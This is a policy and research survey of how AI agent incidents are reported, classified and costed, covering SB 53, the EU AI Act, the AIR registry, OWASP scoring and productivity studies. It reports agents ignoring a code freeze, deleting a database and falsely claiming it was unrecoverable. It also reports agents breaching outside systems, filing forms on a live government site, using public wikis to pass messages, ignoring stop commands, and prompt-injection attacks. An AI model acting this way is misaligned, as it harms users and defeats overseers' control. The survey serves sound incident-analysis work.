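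Whether EU law required a report is also disputed. OpenAI notified the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks the reporting rules probably don't apply because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. Fischer and Presta point out that the breach didn't obviously cause any of the four harms the Act lists. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding.

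An event below SB 53's reporting threshold can still have serious legal consequences. On November 16, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. He calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up related profits, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. SB 53's threshold would not distinguish this incident from a typing error, so it is not a reliable general measure of seriousness.

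### Visa forms, a police tip and a wiki

An Anthropic model caused a much smaller incident during testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had never been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October.

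These applications seem to fall well below both the EU and the California thresholds. Nobody was hurt, and Hoefer's account mentions no attempt to deceive Anthropic. Officials presumably spent some time establishing what had happened, but Hoefer doesn't say how much.

New federal guidance would probably classify the event differently. In October, three US agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary practices for developers. They define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions nobody instructed it to take and so compromises its operator's controls, whether or not outsiders are harmed. Hoefer thinks the visa applications closely resemble such an incident. The guidance also defines control near misses and sets up channels for reporting them.

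Like Microsoft's agent scale, this definition covers failures of control but not bad work. Submitting a harmless form on the wrong website could therefore qualify, but the overnight task wouldn't.

Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. This is closer to fabricated guidance, because officers could have spent hours following it. Anthropic discovered the tip in late September and told the department in early October, and the police criticized the delay. A 15-day rule like California's might not have shortened that delay, since the period starts when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic could have met the deadline even though the police had the false tip for more than two months.

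OpenAI's agents wrote to several public websites, including a dormant German-language wiki, and used them as a message board. Hennis compares this "wiki incident" with the EU definition and finds no death, no disrupted infrastructure and no apparent breach of fundamental rights. One could argue that the messages harmed property, but filling an abandoned wiki with them is unlikely to count as serious harm. Hennis says this is his own reading and not a regulator's ruling. OpenAI later said that its disclosure practices needed to expand.

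### Why legislators set a high threshold

California's legislators had reasons to focus on catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and commissioned experts to recommend a better approach. They advised policymakers to consider marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The Assembly committee explains that SB 53 therefore covers conduct that once required expertise, such as designing a weapon or launching a large cyberattack. This standard gives little reason to cover an agent that opens the wrong folder, because people and ordinary software have always made such mistakes.

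Legislators also wanted to limit the burden on companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a $100 million revenue threshold to an earlier draft "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The final law raised the threshold to $500 million for its strictest duties, but smaller developers of frontier models must still report critical safety incidents. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

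Politics also influenced the law. The committee lists changes made "to address opposition concerns", including one that limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, told KQED that he had worked hard with Governor Newsom to produce a meaningful bill that the governor would sign. Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

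Arnold and Llerena accept narrow categories for demanding duties but think they make little sense when a company only has to file a basic report. A disaster that kills more than 50 people will become public anyway, so the government learns very little from a law limited to such events. They also object that officials may need a report to find out whether a model deceived its developer, yet the law requires a report only if it did. Their case for broader reporting is convincing for security failures but weaker for lost hours, because regulators would receive many more reports and could do little about most of them.

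### Proposals for change

By August, about a month after disclosing the breach, OpenAI itself had asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Researchers have since made more detailed proposals, most of which concern dangerous behavior rather than everyday losses.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases and for plans to fix the failures. These changes would probably have made the Hugging Face breach reportable. The visa applications might also be reportable, depending on how legislators defined a near miss.

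The brief doesn't propose lost time, missed deadlines or eroded trust as reasons to report. But it also recommends requiring companies to preserve specified data and giving investigators more reliable ways to identify which agent acted, which could make such losses easier to trace. Good logs could show, for example, how long a false status message went unchallenged, though investigators would still have to ask the people who relied on it how many hours they lost.

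In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University argues that New York shouldn't rely on the amount of computing power used in training to decide which systems the law covers, because smaller models can also run capable agents. The lab prefers criteria based on autonomy, tool use and where an agent works. It also wants reporting to extend beyond the original developer to the other companies that supply and deploy a system.

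This would do more for ordinary office failures than a lower threshold alone, since a company that sells or runs an agent is much more likely to hear that it has wasted customers' time. The lab also recommends common standards for incident reports and cheaper ways to file them. A standard form could include fields for hours lost and deadlines missed, although Matias and Zhang don't propose any in their summary. They warn that the New York law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and a longer form could strengthen that incentive.

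Fischer and Presta, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), are more concerned with companies' freedom to decide how, when and what to report. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test. A stricter duty to notify victims could save them time and might preserve some trust, since OpenAI later apologized for its handling of the Australian case. Such a duty would limit how long a company could stay silent, but it would not record what harm the failure had done.

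Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers could report less urgent events periodically and that the law could let them combine and anonymize the reports, which would suit diffuse harm better. Their proposal is for security and safety failures, but the same method would work for small losses. An agent's vendor could report once a quarter that a repeated fault had affected 300 customers and wasted an estimated 12,000 hours of their time, instead of filing 300 separate reports. Someone would have to collect data on those hours from customers. The EU's incident rules for banks count time, which shows that a regulator can require this kind of measurement.

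A broader duty to report could also make companies less open. Laseter, quoted in UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026), warns that badly designed rules could discourage voluntary reporting and leave government and industry less informed. Hoefer adds that a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what a company knew and when. GovAI proposes testing safe harbors, which would give companies some legal protection if they reported early and honestly. The protection would have to be strong for reports of lost hours, because customers could use a vendor's exact figures to calculate a refund.

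## The Agent Incident Registry and other schemes made for agents

The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) covers only AI agents, so its creators could ask for details that general databases record inconsistently, such as how much an agent did on its own and whether a safeguard worked. According to Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* page, AIR should give each agent failure a permanent number that everyone can cite, as CVE does for software vulnerabilities. AIR has no severity levels, and Kumar and colleagues warn against using it for automated severity decisions. But anyone writing a severity rubric for agents would want the facts that AIR tries to collect.

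### From 602 candidates to 487 records

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of sources, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, and found 602 candidates. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record needed a retrievable source and a quotation from it that establishes the event. The researchers set aside another 52 leads that did not meet this requirement. One curator assigned the labels. A second person checked them all but could see the curator's choices, so the paper gives no measure of agreement between the two.

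An AIR record can stand for a single event, an attack campaign, a coordinated security advisory or a distinct vulnerability. A campaign with thousands of victims counts as one record, the same as a single deleted folder. If an agent failed 300 teams in the same way and someone published the failures as one pattern, AIR might hold only one record of them. This keeps one fault from filling the catalog, but it also means the number of records doesn't measure how many people were harmed.

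AIR separates realized harm, where a party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability, where someone showed that harm was possible. In June 2025, for example, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data even if the user never clicked it. AIR codes this as demonstrated because no source describes harm to a customer.

The realized-harm label is a yes or no, with no minimum amount of harm. The overnight task would qualify if the team published an account of it, because five people lost a day. AIR therefore doesn't leave out harms for being too small, as most of the other schemes do, but it gives the same label to a lost morning as to a ruined company.

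### Why 24% is not a failure rate

For their main analysis, Kumar and colleagues use the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action itself. Of these, 81 involved realized harm, or 24%. It would be easy to read this as the chance that an agent's failure hurts someone, but the share depends mostly on how events become public, as the figures for the full catalog show:

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm |
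|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure, with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm. Without that site, the share of records with realized harm rises to 31%. If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations, the share across all records would fall to 19% without any agent becoming safer. Nobody knows how many times people ran agents without trouble, and companies seldom report when a safeguard works.

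The same problem affects comparisons within the catalog. Harm occurred in 8% of the records about assistants, which do little on their own, and in 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. But 76 of the 83 assistant records are disclosures or demonstrations, where harm is rare by design. Among safety failures alone, harm occurred in all four assistant records and in 13 of the 16 for fully autonomous agents. That is too few records to show that assistants are worse, but enough to show that the 54% figure is weak evidence against autonomy.

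Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that could affect which events they collect and how they code them. They plan a correction process independent of the employer, but it wasn't running when they froze the data. A security company has a commercial reason to look hardest for attacks, although the 92 failures without an attacker suggest that the researchers looked for other kinds of failure too.

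### What the sources leave out

AIR has several fields that would help someone estimate how much harm a failure did, including bands for the agent's authority, the reversibility of its action and financial loss. All three bands had too little data to analyze. The level of tool access is unknown for all 487 records, and the sources for 390 of them (about 80%) contain no information on how controls performed. Enkrypt AI says every record is coded for the presence and outcome of guardrails, but for most records the code can only be "unknown".

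This omission comes from missing data, so more careful coding wouldn't fix it. Security researchers write about how an attack works and journalists write about what the agent destroyed, but neither may find out whether the company had a backup. The company can usually answer that question before it turns the agent on. Wang and colleagues mention a scheme from the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, that adjusts real-time monitoring to an action's stakes and reversibility. A company that followed it would have assessed reversibility before anything went wrong.

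### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to freeze all changes, but it deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and over 1,196 company profiles, by SaaStr's count.

The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier state, couldn't restore it. The rollback worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). The Stack found that Replit's quick-start guide said a rollback also undoes changes to the database, but SaaStr explains that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on rollbacks. The agent had therefore given a confident answer about a feature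 it had little information about, and Lemkin might have given up on data he could still recover.

The deletion is record AIR-2025-0061. Kumar and colleagues give its autonomy level and describe the data loss as real, and AIR's definitions suggest where the other facts would go:

| Fact | Place in AIR |
|---|---|
| The agent ran several destructive commands without separate approval, during a task Lemkin had given it | Autonomy: semi-autonomous |
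| Nobody attacked the agent | Disclosure class: safety failure |
| SaaStr lost data, at least for a time | Realized harm: yes |
| Lemkin had ordered a freeze | Guardrail and whether the agent bypassed it |
| The rollback restored the data | Reversibility |
| The agent said recovery was impossible | No specific field |
| How long Lemkin believed it | No field |
| Hours he spent on recovery and checking | No field |
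| Whether he went on using Replit | No field |

A curator could put the last four facts in a note, but nobody could then sort or add them up across records.

Lemkin probably didn't believe the agent for long. LatestLY reproduces his posts about the deletion and the successful rollback, both dated July 18. The Register dates the rollback post to July 19, possibly because of a time difference.

The hours he lost are much harder to establish. SaaStr mentions more than 100 hours of work over nine days before the deletion, and Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) quotes Lemkin as saying he had spent 80 hours on it in a week. Both figures are for work he put in, most of which presumably survived because the rollback succeeded. He lost the time he spent recovering and checking the data, plus whatever time he had wasted on the agent's fake data and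 false test reports. None of these accounts gives a figure for that loss. A hurried rater could easily enter 100 hours when the loss may have been much smaller.

The agent's own account would have been no better. It said it had "destroyed months of work in seconds" (Fortune, 2025), though the coding had taken nine days. Lemkin also asked it to rate the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale, but it was in a poor position to judge because it had been wrong about whether the data still existed.

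Public records of the case have similar problems. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in its automated monitor, wrongly reports "permanent data loss". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* is more accurate, and its description mentions that the false claim delayed recovery and that users came to distrust the product. But it has the same classification as the deleted family photographs, so a reader would have to open the description to learn about either effect.

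PointGuard AI, a security vendor, did include trust in its score for the incident. It gave business impact a 4, citing data loss, downtime, wasted resources and eroded trust. It gave exploitability a 7, although nobody had exploited anything. Combining four kinds of damage into one number makes incidents easier to rank, but a reader can't tell whether business impact would have scored lower if Lemkin had still trusted the product.

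Lemkin's loss of confidence is fairly well documented. He went back to Replit on July 19 with less enthusiasm. The next day, the agent broke another freeze, and he concluded that the service wasn't ready for its intended non-technical users. He later told Fortune that if it happened again, he would challenge the agent's claim about the deletion instead of relying on it. This loss of trust is sensible, and the harm to him is mostly the extra time he would spend checking. Replit's chief executive offered him a refund, according to SFist (2025). Lemkin had mentioned roughly $800 in usage charges by July 17, so even a full refund of that amount would be level 1 on the MIT tracker's scale.

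In a similar failure in April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, in about nine seconds. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) does give a duration, mentioning a 30-hour outage in its summary, and classes the event as an incident because it harmed property and communities. As with the AWS outage, the 30 hours measure service downtime rather than the time people lost.

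### Twelve ways that people and agents fail each other

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University instead classified what went wrong between the agent and the people around it. They started with all 3,754 records in AIAAIC and the AIID. They searched for agent products, the databases' "agentic" tags and "agent" or "bot" in titles, which gave them 950 candidates after they removed duplicates. They read the linked reports and excluded 255 cases with no real agent, no actual harm or no failure in the interaction with people. That left 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026.

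A check of 280 randomly sampled records that the search had passed over found 23 that should have been included. At that rate, the search missed about 228 incidents, so the 695 are roughly three quarters of the qualifying incidents in the two databases. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the omissions cast more doubt on the counts than on the categories.

Two of the researchers developed 12 failure modes from a subset of 200 incidents, revising the definitions more than 16 times. They then independently coded 139 incidents. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 for the failure modes, far above the 0.31 that the MIT tracker's reviewers reached on severity. The Carnegie Mellon coders had an advantage because they had written the definitions themselves. It's probably also easier to agree on what went wrong than on how bad it was.

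None of the 12 modes is a loss of time, a missed deadline or a fall in trust, because the researchers classified breakdowns and not their consequences. Four modes come close to the losses in the overnight task:

| Loss | Nearest failure mode | Incidents | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated guidance | Unclear provenance: people can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 | 0.92 |
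| Lost time | Failure goes undetected: nobody notices an error before it affects later work or other people | 152 | 0.80 |
| Missed deadline | No effective repair: people can't undo the action or get a remedy | 42 | 0.79 |
| Eroded trust | Unhealthy dependency: people come to rely on the agent too much | 54 | 0.81 |

An incident can have several modes, so adding the counts for each mode would count some incidents more than once. The overnight task would have at least two modes. Its status message described the exhibits as "checked" when nobody had checked them, and the team didn't notice the error until noon.

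The third mode includes a small case that resembles a missed deadline. An agent testing what it could do with a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list. When asked to undo this, it couldn't restore the member's place. The member lost an opportunity because of an agent they had never used, and the financial loss was probably close to zero.

Wang and colleagues have no mode for people who stop relying on an agent that has let them down. The nearest mode covers the opposite problem, excessive trust, and 49 of its 54 incidents involved agents with low autonomy, many of them companion chatbots. They list the Cursor case, in which customers left after a support agent invented a rule, as an example of an unclear agent role.

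Wang and colleagues also list what a better incident record would contain. They found that neither AIAAIC nor the AIID records how autonomously the agent was running, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the result, or who bore the harm. This slightly understates what the AIID records. Its optional CSET taxonomy includes a judgment about autonomy, as Kumar and colleagues point out, and its entry on the Replit deletion names SaaStr, Lemkin, the database's users and other developers as the harmed parties.

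The other three fields would help explain how a small mistake becomes a serious one. In the overnight task, the last human input came on Thursday evening, and the agent then worked until six in the morning without a checkpoint. An engineer who saw this pattern in many records would know to have the agent confirm the folder before starting.

Some of these five fields would be harder to fill than others. Autonomy seems feasible, since the Carnegie Mellon coders reached a kappa of 0.95 when they sorted incidents into only two levels. Reversibility is already a field in AIR, but too few sources give enough information to fill it. The number of actions since the last human input would usually have to come from the agent's own logs, which companies rarely publish. Even if all five fields were filled, they would leave out the number of hours people lost.

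### Scoring a vulnerability

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, has the most detailed scoring system of the schemes made for agents. Version 0.8 of its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) came out on March 19, as announced by Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It starts with CVSS, the standard score from 0 to 10 for the severity of a software vulnerability, and adds to it according to what the agent can do:

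uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (*F* / 10) × *T*

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × *M*

*F* is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. They include acting without human approval, having powerful tools, keeping memories between sessions and being able to modify itself. *T* is 1 if attackers already exploit the vulnerability, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if the danger is only theoretical. *M* is 1 with weak protections or none, 0.83 with partial protections and 0.67 with strong ones. Scores from 4.0 are medium, from 7.0 high and from 9.0 critical.

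In one of OWASP's examples, a programming flaw causes several agents to keep incomplete logs. The CVSS score is 5.3, *F* is 6.5 and *T* is 0.97, so the uplift is 4.7 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 2.96. With no protections, the AIVSS score is 8.3, which moves the flaw from medium to high severity. The reasoning behind the uplift is sound, because a flaw that exposes a database is worse in an agent that can read the data and email it to a competitor than in a program that only prints reports.

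However, the formula gives odd scores at the extremes. If *F* is 8 and the other values are at their defaults, even a trivial flaw scores about 7.8, so every vulnerability in that agent is rated high or critical. With strong protections, the worst possible flaw scores 6.7, which is medium. OWASP describes the 0.67 as provisional and plans to adjust it as companies report their experience.

The overnight task is hard to score under AIVSS because a CVSS rater has to decide how an attacker would reach the system, how complicated the attack would be and what privileges it would require. Nobody attacked the agent, and choosing the wrong folder isn't a vulnerability in the usual sense. A rater could still enter a CVSS score of 0 and an *F* of 6, which gives an AIVSS score of 5.8. But the agent would get the same score on a night when it did the job perfectly, because the formula doesn't take into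 account what happened.

This is not a fault in a system that helps engineers decide what to repair before anyone gets hurt. The system also covers accidents. OWASP describes an agent that misreads an instruction to clear a cache and deletes a whole directory, and its example of the incomplete logs involves no attacker. But the system can only score a technical weakness. In the Replit case, that could be the lack of separation between the test database and the live one, which Replit fixed soon afterwards. The score would leave out the agent's false statement about recovery and the hours Lemkin lost.

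### False guidance and failures without an attacker

OWASP also publishes a list of the ten main risks for agentic applications, which AIR uses to classify how incidents happen. One of the ten is "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", which Kumar and colleagues define as a person relying too much on deceptive or incorrect output from an agent and then taking the consequential action. Despite its name, the category doesn't require anyone to exploit that trust deliberately.

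This treats false guidance as the mechanism by which harm reaches people, so a false message and its results don't count as separate losses. The overnight task fits reasonably well, since the team believed the status message and spent the morning on work that relied on it.

The rule fits less well when false guidance leads someone to do nothing. If Lemkin had believed recovery was impossible and never tried the rollback, SaaStr would have lost its data permanently through his inaction. A strict curator might not apply the label, because the agent took the consequential action when it deleted the database.

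AIR has 36 records in which a person acted on an AI system's output, and 31 of them involved realized harm. These 36 records are separate from the 336 behind the 24% figure, which covers only harm that agents did directly. They are therefore the place to start when estimating how often false guidance hurts people, though they depend on publicity as much as the rest of the catalog does.

Developers could find such failures by testing before release, but security tests tend to cover attacks instead. Kumar and colleagues compared AIR with InjecAgent, a 2024 set of 1,054 test cases that combine 17 tools with 62 attacks. Each case hides an attacker's instructions in the data that a tool returns to the agent. None of AIR's 92 safety failures involved an attacker, and 87 of them caused real harm.

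An agent could pass all 1,054 InjecAgent cases and still delete a database during a freeze. It would be unfair to fault InjecAgent for this, since it was designed to test resistance to hidden instructions. The comparison also covers only one set of tests, and Kumar and colleagues caution that the number of records in AIR shouldn't decide what developers test first. To catch failures like the deletion, they suggest varying the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions and the means of recovery, without any hostile text. For the overnight task, a tester could put last year's exhibits in a folder with a name similar to this year's, then check which folder the agent opens and what it reports in the morning.

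## Measured losses of time and missed deadlines

AIR has no field for the hours that people lose, and a curator could fill one in only if somebody had measured those hours. Most available measurements cover work with AI in general and compare total time with and without it. They include jobs that went well, whereas a severity rubric rates only failures, so a team's net saving over a year can hide a Friday on which it lost 40 hours.

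### From a slowdown to a probable speedup

The best-known measurement is a randomized trial by METR, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on software projects they had worked on for about five years. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

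The trial estimated that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. An incident report that relies on people's own estimates of the time they lost to AI could therefore be wrong even about whether they lost any.

With AI allowed, the developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They also spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, so not all of this was a net loss.

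These models are now old. In August 2025 METR started a second experiment with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these results:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of them, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
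| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer estimates suggest a speedup, though neither rules out a small slowdown. METR considers them unreliable, mainly because more developers now refuse to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the true speedup is likely to be larger. Some developers also did other work while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to record. People lose little time waiting for an agent if they have other useful work to do.

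Other evidence from 2026 suggests larger gains. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as they had in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though some colleagues disagree. Epoch AI examined the public code for OpenAI's Codex agent and found that, on a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI.

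In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR is cautious about both results because only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgment, reported the smallest gains in value. Even if the reported gains are heavily discounted, the 2025 slowdown no longer describes coding with AI well.

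None of these averages shows how much time people lose when something goes wrong. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) reanalyzed the data from METR's first trial and found that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The range is so wide because developers did each task only once, either with AI or without it. The 19% slowdown could therefore come from small delays on most tasks, or from a few severe delays that outweighed many modest savings, and an incident team would only want to hear about the severe delays.

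### Time saved by one person and lost by another

*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) analyzes answers from 412 employees in a 2026 survey at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Technical staff said in 91% of their evaluations that a coding agent had saved them time that week, with a median saving of 10 hours. Of the 299 employees who answered a question about colleagues' work, 55% had handled material they suspected was AI-generated. Those employees lost an average of 1.6 hours a week to it.

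Subtracting the 1.6 hours lost from the 10 hours saved does not give a valid net gain, because one figure is a mean and the other a median, and they cover different groups. It is also unclear from the wording whether the 1.6 hours is an average for all 299 people or only for the 55%. If it covers only the 55%, the average across everyone is about 0.9 hours. Both figures are self-reported, and METR's trial gives good reason to doubt such estimates. Still, the savings would have to be greatly exaggerated for the reported losses to cancel them out.

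The losses fall unevenly. Team leads were more likely than other employees to handle suspected AI material (73% against 50%), but reported no more benefit. The question about hours saved covered only the respondent's own tool, so someone could truthfully report saving ten hours even if colleagues spent twelve hours fixing the resulting drafts. Respondents who complained about wrong or low-quality output reported the same median saving as the others, nine hours. A company that tracked only hours saved would probably miss these failures.

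In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents, or 18.9%, described AI as moving work to the recipient instead of removing it. One hated getting AI-generated documents with a note asking the reader to verify them, and compared this to "subcontracting the work to ME". *Queue & AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which errors that pass review create correction work later, often for someone else. Average time savings on individual tasks can therefore overstate what the organization gains.

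Rework is common even when people are satisfied with the result. *Atria Dawn* (2026) covers 627 tasks that people did with AI agents, and 56.5% of them needed substantive revision. But the AI made the changes itself after human feedback in about three quarters of those cases, and people used nearly all of the output in some form. A revision rate therefore doesn't measure lost time, because a comment that takes a minute to write counts the same as an afternoon of editing.

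### What an error may cost before the agent stops paying

Lijo offers a way to put savings and failures in the same units. The net saving per task is:

net saving = minutes saved − (extra uncaught errors per task × minutes each error costs later)

In Lijo's example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks. It saves time overall only if an error takes less than 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes to deal with. The overnight task used up 40 person-hours, or 2,400 minutes. If each extra error took that long, the tool would lose an average of 54 minutes per task, even though it saved time on 97 tasks out of 100. An agent that saved two hours per task would break even if one task in twenty ended that badly.

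Checking reduces the number of uncaught errors but takes time itself. Lijo borrows a formula from the theory of search to find the best balance:

*V* = *κ* ln(*q* / *q*†), where *q*† = *κ* / (*c* − *R*)

*V* is the number of minutes to spend checking, *κ* is the average time it takes to find an existing error, and *q* is the chance that the work contains one. *c* is the loss from an uncaught error, and *R* is the loss from repairing a caught one. When *q* is below the threshold *q*†, checking isn't worth the time.

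In the overnight task, catching the mistake first thing on Friday would have saved the morning's 20 person-hours, so *c* − *R* is 1,200 minutes. If the agent is wrong one night in five and a mistake takes five minutes to find on average, *q*† is about 0.4% and the best checking time is about 19 minutes. If the agent is wrong one night in fifty, the best checking time falls to about 8 minutes. These figures leave out the missed review round, which would justify checking for longer in both cases.

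The formula assumes that the checker knows the error rate and finds errors at a steady pace. When Lijo simulated other patterns of search, the logarithmic rule failed. But too much confidence still made the work faster and worse, or at best left it unchanged.

Lijo also tested this with AI reviewers, which had nine figures in each business brief to check against company filings. When Lijo told a reviewer that errors in the drafts were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer figures. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. People may behave differently, but a study that only timed the reviewers would have recorded the skipped checks as time saved.

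### A yearly cost for a company of 10,000

The most widely quoted estimate of lost time comes from a September 2025 survey by BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford's Social Media Lab. They asked US desk workers about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't accomplish the task. According to BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI “workslop”*, 40% had received workslop in the past month and spent an average of 1 hour and 51 minutes dealing with each instance. BetterUp gives the sample as 1,004 people in one place and 1,150 in others, but the results are close enough for a rough estimate.

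Nolan (2025), in *Is AI-generated ‘workslop’ to blame for a lack of productivity gains?*, reports that the researchers used time spent and self-reported salaries to calculate a cost of $186 a month per employee. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* applies this only to the 40% who receive workslop. At $50 an hour, one instance costs about $93, so $186 corresponds to two instances a month. For a company with 10,000 employees, the yearly cost is:

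10,000 × 40% × 2 instances × 1.85 hours × $50 × 12 months = $8.88 million

This is close to BetterUp's own figure of $9 million, which covers 96,000 instances and almost 178,000 hours. Each instance is far below the MIT tracker's $10,000 threshold, so all 96,000 would get the lowest level.

The weakest assumption is that nobody would have lost these hours without AI. Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, points out that people sent each other bad work long before AI, and that the survey didn't ask how much time good AI work had saved. BetterUp's results support part of this objection, since the 1 hour and 51 minutes is only about 20 minutes longer than the sender would have needed to do the job without AI. A BetterUp researcher quoted in AB magazine makes the same comparison. If the real loss is 20 minutes per instance, the yearly cost falls to $1.6 million, less than a fifth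 of the first estimate.

The company and the recipient would reasonably disagree about which figure to use. Most of the work has moved from the sender to the recipient, so the company loses little, but the recipient loses nearly two hours. An incident record should therefore list the hours lost by each person affected, or at least separate the people who used the AI from those who had to deal with the result.

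JetBrains' figure is higher, at 1.6 hours a week per employee, or about seven hours a month. If that average covers only the people affected, the loss across all employees is just under four hours a month. The BetterUp calculation gives 1.5 hours a month across all employees. The difference doesn't show that the problem grew between 2025 and 2026, because JetBrains is a software company where almost everyone uses AI, while BetterUp surveyed desk workers in general. Neither survey separates agents from other AI tools, and much workslop probably comes from people who paste a chatbot's answer into a document.

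### Technicians nobody needed

One agent failure wasted people's time on a much larger scale. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 194*, an Australian telecommunications company's bot for handling network incidents sent far too many technicians into the field in early 2018. Staff tried to stop it, but Wang and colleagues report that it kept dispatching people.

The evidence for the cost is thin. The database entry links to only one report, which the AI Incident Database's *Report 1621* identifies as a 2020 Medium post titled "A Lesson Worth $11 Million". If the loss was $11 million and each wasted visit cost $200, the bot sent technicians out needlessly about 55,000 times.

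On the MIT tracker's scale, a $200 visit is level 1, while a single incident costing $11 million is level 3. The AIID's editors naturally treated all the visits as one incident because one bot at one company caused them, so a rater can see the full loss. With workslop, the same amount of wasted time comes from thousands of people using different tools, and no editor would think of it as one event.

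The bot is much older than today's language-model agents, but newer agents can be just as hard to stop. Wang and colleagues describe an agent built with OpenClaw that began deleting emails from the Gmail inbox of an alignment director at Meta. It kept going despite the stop commands she sent from her phone, and had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer to shut it down.

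### Why an hour can cost three months

Lost hours add up gradually, but the harm from a delay can jump when it causes a missed deadline. Suppose the team in the overnight task needed seven hours to redo the exhibits. With a 5 p.m. deadline, they had to start by 10 a.m. If someone had noticed the wrong dates at 9, the team would have spent the day redoing the exhibits and filed on time. If no one had noticed until 11, the team would have missed the deadline and lost three months.

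A simple formula separates the two kinds of cost:

cost = (hours lost × hourly cost) + *F*, where *F* applies only if the delay is longer than the slack

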